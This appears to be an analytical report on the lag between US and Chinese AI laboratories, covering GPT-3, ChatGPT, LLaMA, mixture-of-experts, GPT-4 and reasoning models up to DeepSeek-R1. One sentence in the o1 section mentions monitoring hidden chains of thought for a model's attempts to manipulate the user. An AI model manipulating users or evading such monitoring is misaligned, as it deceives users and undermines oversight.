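# How quickly frontier AI techniques diffuse to research groups in China

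## What spreads between AI laboratories and how the delay is measured

Most of the methods for building large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appeared first at a few US companies. Chinese companies adopted them months later, sometimes from a published paper and sometimes by working out how a US developer had built its product. The delay matters to companies and governments because it limits how long a US developer can expect to stay ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found that Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

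That figure describes what the models can do. The methods behind them may take more or less time to spread, so the two delays need separate measurements. Both delays are counted from the frontier, the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. The "public frontier" includes only models that developers have released.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a design called an architecture. Most leading models use a version of the transformer, an architecture whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the relevant parts of the input. Training sets these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages that need different resources.

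In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Many developers then add a shorter "mid-training" stage on more carefully chosen data.

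Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoning model that works through problems in steps, or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests.

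All of this consumes compute, the processing power that developers use to run experiments, train models and serve users. For training, researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the field's standard approximation,

$$C \approx 6NT$$

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *T* is the number of training tokens. The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights at a time. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. An RL token costs more than a pretraining token, about 8*N* to 10*N*, because the model has to write each attempt before the developer can train on it.

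Olmo 7B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, shows how unequal the stages are. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the model's developers used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for mid-training and 45 billion for post-training. The model has seven billion parameters, so the formula gives about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is more than 250 times larger.

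A laboratory that already has a good base model can therefore try a new post-training method for a small fraction of what the base model cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed figure of about $294,000 for the compute used in the reinforcement learning stage of R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A new pretraining method is harder to adopt because the laboratory has to train a new base model, which costs far more. AI laboratories also spend most of their compute budgets on experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

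### What can pass from one laboratory to another

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines diffusion as the spread of "artifacts" among actors, and counts trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights as artifacts. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run a model better, as distinct from the model's weights. It spreads most easily through papers and technical reports that anyone can read.

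Rethink Priorities distinguishes two ways of using such a paper. "Replication" means training a new model from scratch with an identical architecture and getting within 2% of the original's scores. "Incremental research" means making a small change to an existing method and getting a result that is as good or better. Incremental research was more common among the early models that resembled OpenAI's GPT-3, so a search for exact copies would miss most of the spread.

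Papers leave out a good deal of engineering know-how, such as which data to mix in what proportion, how to keep thousands of chips working together, and which promising ideas failed at scale. Rethink Priorities estimated that the core team for a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more. This know-how spreads mostly when researchers change employers or talk to friends at other companies. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* also lists theft and leaks as possible routes.

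Weights can spread too. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Whoever downloads the weights gets the model's abilities without paying for the training, and can train the model further. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the US company Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and added more pretraining on code followed by RL. But it is hard to tell from the weights how a developer made a model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a project that publishes its whole development process, observes that developers of open-weight models rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind them.

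Capabilities can spread even from a closed model through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can speed up developers who are behind. Distillation that breaks the provider's terms of use is called unauthorised distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models.

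The mere knowledge that something works is the easiest thing to pass on. Rethink Priorities judged that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities did more than any other factor to speed up the models that followed it, ahead of sponsored compute and free software tools. Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips in 2020, but they seemed to lack the conviction that such a model would be so useful. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others know that the effort is worthwhile and assign people to it. Keeping the methods secret cannot prevent this if the product is on sale.

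Similar models can also appear without any transfer, because two groups reading the same earlier work may reach the same idea. A Chinese model released six months after a similar American one may be the result of copying, but the dates alone do not prove it.

### The main laboratories

The companies below developed most of the leading models. The last column lists each company's usual practice and the exceptions that affect comparisons between countries.

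| Developer | Models | How it usually releases them |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| OpenAI | GPT series, o-series, ChatGPT | Closed, with an open-weight exception in gpt-oss (2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Closed; open weights for the smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | Open weights for Llama; closed for Muse Spark (2026) |
| xAI | Grok | Mostly closed |
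| **China** | | |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Open weights |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, with ties to Tsinghua University | GLM | Open weights |
| Alibaba, the e-commerce group | Qwen | Open weights for many models; closed for some of the largest |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M series | Open weights |
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Doubao | Mostly closed |

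### Technique lag and capability lag

The technique lag is the time from the first public demonstration of a method to the first comparable Chinese model that uses it. The start is usually easy to date, but dating the end requires judging whether a smaller or weaker model is comparable, and whether it uses the same method when its developer has only partly described how it was built.

The capability lag is the time between a US model reaching a level of measured ability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. It takes no account of how either developer got there. Calculating it requires a common scale, and the most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standardised tests. Let *U*(*s*) be the best score of any US model available at date *s*, and *C*(*t*) the best score of any Chinese model available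 at date *t*. The capability lag at date *t* is then

$$L(t) = t - \max\{\,s \le t : U(s) \le C(t)\,\}$$

The lag is the time since the US frontier was last at or below the level of today's best Chinese model. If the best Chinese model matches or exceeds the current US frontier, the lag is zero.

For example, suppose the US frontier starts at 100 points in month 0 and gains one point a month until month 20, then two points a month. The Chinese frontier starts at 92 and gains one point a month throughout.

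| Month | US score | Chinese score | Month when the US stood at the Chinese score | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 112 | 12 | 8 months |
| 26 | 132 | 118 | 18 | 8 months |
| 32 | 144 | 124 | 22 | 10 months |
| 40 | 160 | 132 | 26 | 14 months |

By month 26, the US has been progressing at double speed for half a year. The difference in points has grown from 8 to 14, but the lag is still 8 months because China is only now reaching scores that the US reached before it sped up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous commentator, distinguishes two ways to view such a gap. The backward-looking gap, which the formula measures, is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, 8 months in this example. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level,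 here 14 months. A developer's lead time, which is how long it can expect to have a capability before a given rival does, depends on the forward-looking gap, and estimating it requires a forecast.

Real frontiers also move in steps, since developers release a model every few weeks or months. Suppose US developers release a model scoring 110 in month 10 and one scoring 120 in month 20, and a Chinese developer releases one scoring 112 in month 24. The US frontier stayed at 110 until month 20, so the formula gives a lag of four months. Counting from the US model that the Chinese one has just beaten gives fourteen months. A straight line between the two US releases crosses 112 in month 12, which gives a lag of twelve months. All three answers are defensible, and scaling01 reports the first two measures as a range, along with an estimate from fitted trend lines. The trend lines smooth out the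 steps but hide any sudden change of pace.

The steps also make the lag rise and fall from week to week. It grows by a day every day while the best Chinese model stays the same, then drops when a better one comes out. Epoch AI therefore repeats the calculation for each day and averages the results, treating scores within one ECI point of each other as equal. The rule for what counts as a match has a large effect on the average. In a similar comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the closed model was not significantly better. It found that requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher would lengthen the average lag by half.

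The technique lag is often the shorter of the two, because a laboratory can learn a method long before it can use it at full scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that understood a rival's innovation on the day of release would still need a new training run of perhaps three months, while the leader kept advancing. Compute also limits how much a laboratory gains from the method. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and some innovations, including the transformer, bring larger gains at larger training scales.

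A Chinese laboratory may also match a US model's scores without reproducing the technique behind them, either by distilling the model's outputs or by using a method of its own. If a method appeared first in China, there is no technique lag to measure, although a capability lag may remain.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

Published estimates often compare open-weight models with closed ones, and readers take the result as a measure of China's position. This works fairly well because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier US models are closed. But some open-weight models are not Chinese, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama models from the US and those from the French company Mistral AI. Some Chinese models are also closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

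Companies also switch between open and closed releases. The Chinese search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and Meta has backed away from its earlier advocacy of open ones. The gap between open and closed models could therefore widen if Alibaba stopped publishing weights altogether, or narrow if a US laboratory released a strong open model, without any change in Chinese laboratories' abilities.

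### Why release dates are imperfect

Both lags are measured between public dates, but a model may exist for some time before it is announced. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April, though scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been the same one. Papers can be held back longer, and Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the paper on its Gopher model by nine, counting from when each could have been ready. The public date can also be ambiguous. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so any lag measured from o3 differs by almost four months depending on which date is used.

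Chinese developers also delay releasing finished models, and only the difference between the US and Chinese delays distorts the measured capability lag. If a US company waits three months to release a finished model and a Chinese company waits one, models finished eight months apart are released six months apart. Companies never release some models, which Epoch AI gives as one reason its comparison of open and closed models may understate the gap. Correcting for this would require knowing when models became usable inside each company, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

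## 2020 to mid-2024: copying from papers and downloadable models

From 2020 to mid-2024, Chinese laboratories learned from abroad mostly by reading research papers and, from 2023, also by studying models that anyone could download. The models of that period are now obsolete, and the leading US companies have since become much more secretive. The period is still worth studying because developers published enough about their early methods to trace what Chinese laboratories adopted and how long they took.

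### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The model had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, but with 175 billion parameters it was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP (estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens). At that size, the model could attempt a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. Earlier models usually needed separate training for each task.

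The paper described the architecture and the main training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights private and let customers use the model only through its own servers. A rival that wanted a similar model of its own had to pay for a training run.

In a study of diffusion for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced what happened next, using case studies of nine models (including GPT-3) and exchanges with about 30 experts. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text one token after another, uses all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. DeepMind was the quickest to produce a better one, Gopher, which it had by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but it published nothing about Gopher for another year. Meta was the first developer to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, publishing OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. OPT-175B scored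 about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks.

Between those dates, incremental research produced nine GPT-3-like models. None of their developers made the weights widely available. OPT-175B changed the main route of diffusion to open publication, because Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and far more people could download a model of this kind than could train one. Cottier doubted that independent discovery had played much part. Without OpenAI's papers, he estimated, another developer would have needed about six more months to reach GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a range of one to 18 months. (Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute.)

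Compute was the largest barrier in his cases. He put the total compute cost of GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, at $49 million, and that of OPT-175B at $6 million. An average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Expertise was the second largest barrier, though a developer could partly replace it with money. Only the top three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 by 2022 with a compute budget of $2 million, but a team of four with only the minimum experience could have done so with $10 million. The method was hardly an obstacle, since the developers in all his cases had published their architectures and training settings.

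Many of these numbers are rough, and some estimates span a factor of ten. Cottier also generalised from a few models of one type. But his ranking of the barriers fits the Chinese cases well.

### Whether the Chinese models matched GPT-3

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) surveys 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, covering images as well as text. The first to resemble GPT-3 was CPM, which Tsinghua University and the state-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in December 2020. CPM had only 2.6 billion parameters and used about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The table shows that the technique lag is longer under stricter standards for what counts as a comparable model.

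| Model | Main developers | Date | Parameters | Technique lag from GPT-3 | Did it match GPT-3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | Tsinghua University, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | December 2020 | 2.6 billion | 6 months | No |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and others | April 2021 | 207 billion | 11 months | Probably not |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | 16 months | In compute; plausibly in Chinese text |
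| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 260 billion | 19 months | Unclear |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 130 billion | 26 months | Yes, in its developers' tests |

PanGu-α was the first Chinese model of GPT-3's size. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) explain that they wanted a Chinese equivalent because GPT-3 worked mainly in English and OpenAI restricted access to it. They took the general architecture from OpenAI's paper, adding one layer, as well as the practice of training a classifier to remove low-quality documents. They trained the model on Chinese hardware, using 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips and Huawei's own training software.

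PanGu-α was probably weaker than GPT-3. VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* gives the training data as 40 billion tokens, and Ding and Xiao also write that the team stopped at that point. Training on that many tokens would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute. The step counts and batch sizes in the PanGu-α report instead multiply out to about 400 billion tokens, but Zeng and colleagues described their models as "still under-trained" because the error rate was still falling when training ended. They reported task scores only for two smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, so there is little basis for saying the full model equalled GPT-3.

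Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, has a better claim. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) reports training its model on five terabytes of Chinese text with 2,128 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most developers use for this work). Ding and Xiao put the compute at 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, against 3,650 for GPT-3. A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a full day. The model set records on Chinese few-shot benchmarks, which suggests that it was about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, though no common test confirms this. According to *YUAN 2.0* (2023), the paper on its successor, it struggled with coding and calculation because its training data contained few examples of logical reasoning.

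Baidu's entry is harder to judge because estimates of its compute conflict. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) describes a 260-billion-parameter model trained with the company's PaddlePaddle software. Ding and Xiao's survey puts the model's compute close to GPT-3's in the text, but at less than a seventh of that in the table. Later test results favour the lower figure, or at least suggest that Baidu used its compute poorly. GLM-130B, which was half the size and divided its training between two languages, beat Titan by about 24% on one set of Chinese tasks and 13% on another.

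GLM-130B is the first Chinese model with good evidence of matching GPT-3. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*GLM-130B*, 2022) trained it between 6 May and 3 July 2022 on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. Training used 3.12 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3. (Ding and Xiao list a much lower figure, apparently because they counted the 96 eight-GPU servers as 96 GPUs.) The model scored 0.9 percentage points above GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 5 points above it on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. The developers made these comparisons themselves, and they had included some prompted tasks in the training data. Cottier nonetheless judged that GLM-130B was probably the better model.

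OpenAI had never disclosed how it kept GPT-3 stable during training, so each team had to find its own solution. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model at this scale, its error would suddenly jump, sometimes ruining the run, and they went through more than 30 failed trials. They traced most of the jumps to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and fixed them by cutting the adjustments to that layer to a tenth of their normal size. They took this method from CogView, an earlier image model from Tsinghua.

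GLM-130B also shows that a group can learn a method well before it can apply it. In March 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla results, which showed that most large models had too many parameters for the amount of data they were trained on. The Tsinghua team knew of these results and tried to train on as many tokens as possible. But it had the cluster for only 60 days and reached about three tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

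### Why cheaper training does not remove the lead

By 2022 a model like GPT-3 cost much less to train than it had in 2020. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what such savings do to the distance between leaders and followers. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training compute and *p* the performance of its model. Then

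$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $f_h$ converts dollars into operations and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve $f_h$, and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Either kind of improvement has two consequences. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more performance, and this helps the developers with the largest budgets too.

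Suppose a leader spends $80 million on a model, a follower can spend $10 million, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability halves each year. After three years, the follower can afford to match the leader's original model. But by then the leader's $80 million buys a model that would have cost $640 million at the start, so the follower is still three years behind.

The savings in practice have been large. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. In 2022 the US company Mosaic claimed it could reproduce GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the original cost. Google, meanwhile, used the efficiency gains to train PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters.

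The conclusion that leaders stay ahead depends on some conditions. If performance on a task has a ceiling, the leader gains little from further progress and followers close the gap, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. In the basic model, every developer also gets each improvement at the same time. If techniques spread with a lag, the follower works with an older version of $f_a$. A leader also pulls further ahead if it raises its spending faster than its rivals. But a leader can give up its advantage by publishing its weights.

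### ChatGPT and the first Chinese chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but it had already made the method public in January, when it described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using scores from a second model trained to predict how people would rank the answers.

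Chinese chatbots followed ChatGPT quickly. Fudan University in Shanghai opened a test version of its MOSS chatbot in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. On 14 March, Zhipu and Tsinghua released ChatGLM-6B, a small model with downloadable weights. Baidu presented its ERNIE Bot two days later, but it showed recorded demonstrations and did not open the service to the general public until the end of August.

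The lag therefore depends heavily on which release it is measured from. Baidu's presentation came three and a half months after ChatGPT but almost 14 months after InstructGPT. For most of that time, Chinese companies could have read about the method but did little with it publicly. ChatGPT then showed how many people wanted such a product, and OpenAI did not offer it in China. Cottier similarly found that publicity about GPT-3 did more than the paper to prompt other developers to start work.

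None of these early chatbots matched ChatGPT. Developers had reproduced its training method within months, but their base models were smaller or less capable, and they had less experience with human feedback.

### LLaMA and the models built on its design

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Meta meant to give the weights only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially without charge.

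The weights saved other developers money. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Alessio Fanelli, a venture capitalist and podcast host, described LLaMA and the French Mistral models as "a GPU donation to the public." A company could start from a model that had cost perhaps $20 million in compute and adapt it for about a thousand dollars.

The most important Chinese developers instead took LLaMA's design and trained their own weights from scratch. Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, did so with Baichuan-7B in June 2023, a technique lag of less than four months. Alibaba's first Qwen models followed in August with a modified version of the design. In November the start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B and DeepSeek released its first general language model, both closely based on LLaMA's design. Yi-34B caused an argument because 01.AI had renamed some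 components, which hid the resemblance. The company changed the names back and maintained that it had done all the training itself.

Reusing the design meant a new company could skip many of the trial runs that had taken the GLM-130B team months, because Meta had already shown that the design worked at several sizes. Software written for LLaMA would also run the new model with few changes. The company still had to find the data and pay for the compute, and its model could turn out better or worse than Meta's.

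LLaMA also drew on Chinese research. It used rotary position embeddings, a method of encoding each token's position in the text that researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology had published in 2021. Zeng and colleagues had used this method in GLM-130B before LLaMA existed. Meta's contribution was to combine several published ideas in a strong model that outsiders could inspect and run.

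### Mixture-of-experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, the "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. A small component called the router gives every expert a score for the token, and the layer selects the *k* experts with the highest scores. If *x* is the token's internal representation, the output of the layer is

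$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i* and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. The router learns its scores during training. Developers have to stop it from sending nearly everything to a few favourite experts, because the others would then learn little.

DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024, has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to six of 160 specialised experts and to two more that process every token. The training formula includes only active parameters, so by that formula each training token takes about 9% of the computation it would in an ordinary model of the same total size. The memory saving is much smaller because the computer must keep all the experts loaded. DeepSeek-V2 also introduced multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving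 design that laboratories elsewhere later adopted.

Google demonstrated the mixture-of-experts method in a 600-billion-parameter transformer in June 2020. Alibaba and Tsinghua University had a 100-billion-parameter version, M6, by March 2021, a technique lag of about eight months. Alibaba enlarged M6 to a trillion parameters by the end of May. *PanGu-Σ* (2023) describes a very large Huawei model of the same type.

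These early models also show why total parameters are a poor measure of capability. Alibaba's M6-10T had ten trillion parameters in October 2021, but Ding and Xiao's survey lists its compute as less than 2% of GPT-3's. Much of the press treated parameter count as a measure of capability when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, in 2021. English-language reports presented it as a single system ten times the size of GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao found that it was a series of separate models and that no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

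Chinese groups took longer to produce a mixture-of-experts model that could compete with the best ordinary ones. In mid-2023 the US programmer George Hotz claimed on a podcast that GPT-4 used this architecture, which OpenAI never confirmed. Mistral released the downloadable Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, and one month later DeepSeek published a 16-billion-parameter model with a more finely divided set of experts. DeepSeek had probably started before Mixtral appeared, since a month is very little time to design and train such a model. DeepSeek-V2 followed five months after Mixtral and 14 months after GPT-4.

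### The long wait for a match to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Unlike the GPT-3 paper, its technical report left out the model's size, architecture and training compute. In October Baidu claimed that its new ERNIE 4.0 was as good as GPT-4, which would have meant a capability lag of seven months. A participant in Schneider and Hauser's discussion summed up the announcement as "Trust us," and outsiders had no way to check the claim.

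More convincing evidence came in May 2024 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Yi-Large, a closed model from 01.AI, ranked above the original GPT-4 and close to the newer GPT-4 Turbo. By this measure, Chinese developers took about 14 months to match GPT-4, which is also the longest lag in Epoch AI's later series. Visitors vote for pleasant answers as well as correct ones, however. On MMLU, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B still scored about two points below GPT-4's published score in June 2024.

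Under the stepwise formula for capability lag, China was close to 14 months behind just before it matched GPT-4, because the best US score it had reached dated from before GPT-4. Once a Chinese model passed GPT-4, the comparison moved to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in November 2023, and the lag fell to about six months. The wait for a match was 21 months if counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Zhipu and Tsinghua announced GLM-130B, their match for GPT-3, that same month.

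Developers outside China also found GPT-4 hard to equal. Even Anthropic, OpenAI's strongest American challenger and founded by former OpenAI employees, did not clearly pass GPT-4 until it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out. Chinese developers took perhaps two months longer, so most of the 14 months they needed to match GPT-4 reflects OpenAI's lead over everyone.

Chinese groups took 26 months to demonstrate a match for GPT-3, whose method OpenAI had published, and about 14 months for a later model whose method it had kept secret. Two cases are too few to show how secrecy affects the delay, particularly since Chinese companies had far more reason to spend money on chatbots after ChatGPT. But they suggest that demand and investment affected the delay more than access to the paper did.

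Opinion about the gap changed twice in this period. In April 2023 Ding and Xiao judged that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" those in the West. They relied partly on parameter counts and partly on benchmark results from before GPT-4, so the judgement was already becoming outdated when they published it. By early 2024 the common view was much less favourable. Shawn Wang, Fanelli's co-host, told Jordan Schneider and Hauser that no open model came close even to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. He regarded DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and the makers of Yi as equal in standing to the major US laboratories, but he expected them to make smaller improvements while the large US companies made the large advances. Schneider added that US export controls, which had limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, might turn China into a nation of "GPU poors".

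The interview appeared in August 2024, but the speakers treated Llama 3, which Meta had released in April, as a future model. The part about GPT-4 was also out of date by then. Yi-Large had passed the original version in a public vote, and Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 had come close to the best closed models. DeepSeek-V2 stood out for its low price. DeepSeek charged about one yuan per million input tokens, roughly a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu cut their prices within weeks. Outsiders could download DeepSeek-V2 and measure what it cost to run, which had never been possible with ERNIE 4.0.

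## September 2024 to January 2025: reasoning models reach China

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model that the public could use. Before it answers, it writes a long "chain of thought" in which it tries an approach, checks the steps and starts again if something is wrong. DeepSeek put a similar model online 69 days later. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which was about as good as the full version of o1 at mathematics and competitive programming. This is the best-documented case of a US technique reaching China, because DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed account of the training.

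### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), described the method only in general terms. OpenAI had used large-scale RL to train the model to reason through a chain of thought. The model's scores rose steadily with more compute for this training, and also rose when the model spent longer on each question.

The o1 models scored much higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong US high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems with one attempt at each, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three models scored 51%, 73% and 77% respectively.

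OpenAI's announcement left out most of what a rival would need to copy the model directly. It did not name the base model or the RL algorithm, or give details of the training problems, the scoring of attempts or the compute used. It included a few sample chains of thought, but users saw only a summary of each chain. OpenAI said it hid the full chains for reasons that included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring unaltered chains for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training their models on o1's reasoning.

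### The Chinese responses

Three Chinese companies released reasoning models within about four months.

| Model | Developer | Date | Time since o1-preview | AIME 2024 | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 days | 52.5% | Access through a chatbot |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Late November 2024 | About 11 weeks | 50.0% | Weights |
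| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2025 | About 4 months | 77.5% | A technical report |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 79.8% | Weights and a paper |

DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its November preview matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news report on the preview, gives scores that put it ahead of o1-preview on both tests but behind it on GPQA Diamond and on tests of coding and logic. Users could send the model 50 messages a day. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* reported that DeepSeek had not yet published detailed benchmarks or an account of the training. However, The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted that users could read the whole chain of thought.

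DeepSeek did not disclose how it trained the preview, so the evidence that it used OpenAI's technique is indirect. DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 21% when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens on a problem to 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. OpenAI had shown the same kind of improvement for o1. The technique lag was 69 days if this evidence is enough to count the preview as a comparable model, or 130 days if the method also has to be public.

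Alibaba's QwQ scored higher than o1-preview on the AIME math exam but did much worse on science questions. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, 19 points below the score OpenAI reported for o1-preview.

R1 came much closer to the full o1. The table compares it with the 17 December 2024 version of o1, using figures from R1's developers.

| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
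|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

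DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, so nobody ran the two models under identical conditions. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was weaker on factual knowledge, and its GPQA score was still slightly below that of o1-preview. On AIME 2025, a competition held after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. This suggests that R1's earlier mathematics scores did not come mainly from memorised answers.

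The capability lag depends on which OpenAI date is the starting point. R1 appeared 130 days after OpenAI published o1's scores, but only 46 days after ChatGPT subscribers got the full o1 on 5 December. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had also announced o3, which did far better at mathematics. On the day of R1's release, the stepwise formula, applied to AIME alone, gives a lag of zero if only released models count and 31 days if announced models count too. By any of these measures, China matched o1 much faster than GPT-4, which it took about 14 months to match.

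### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

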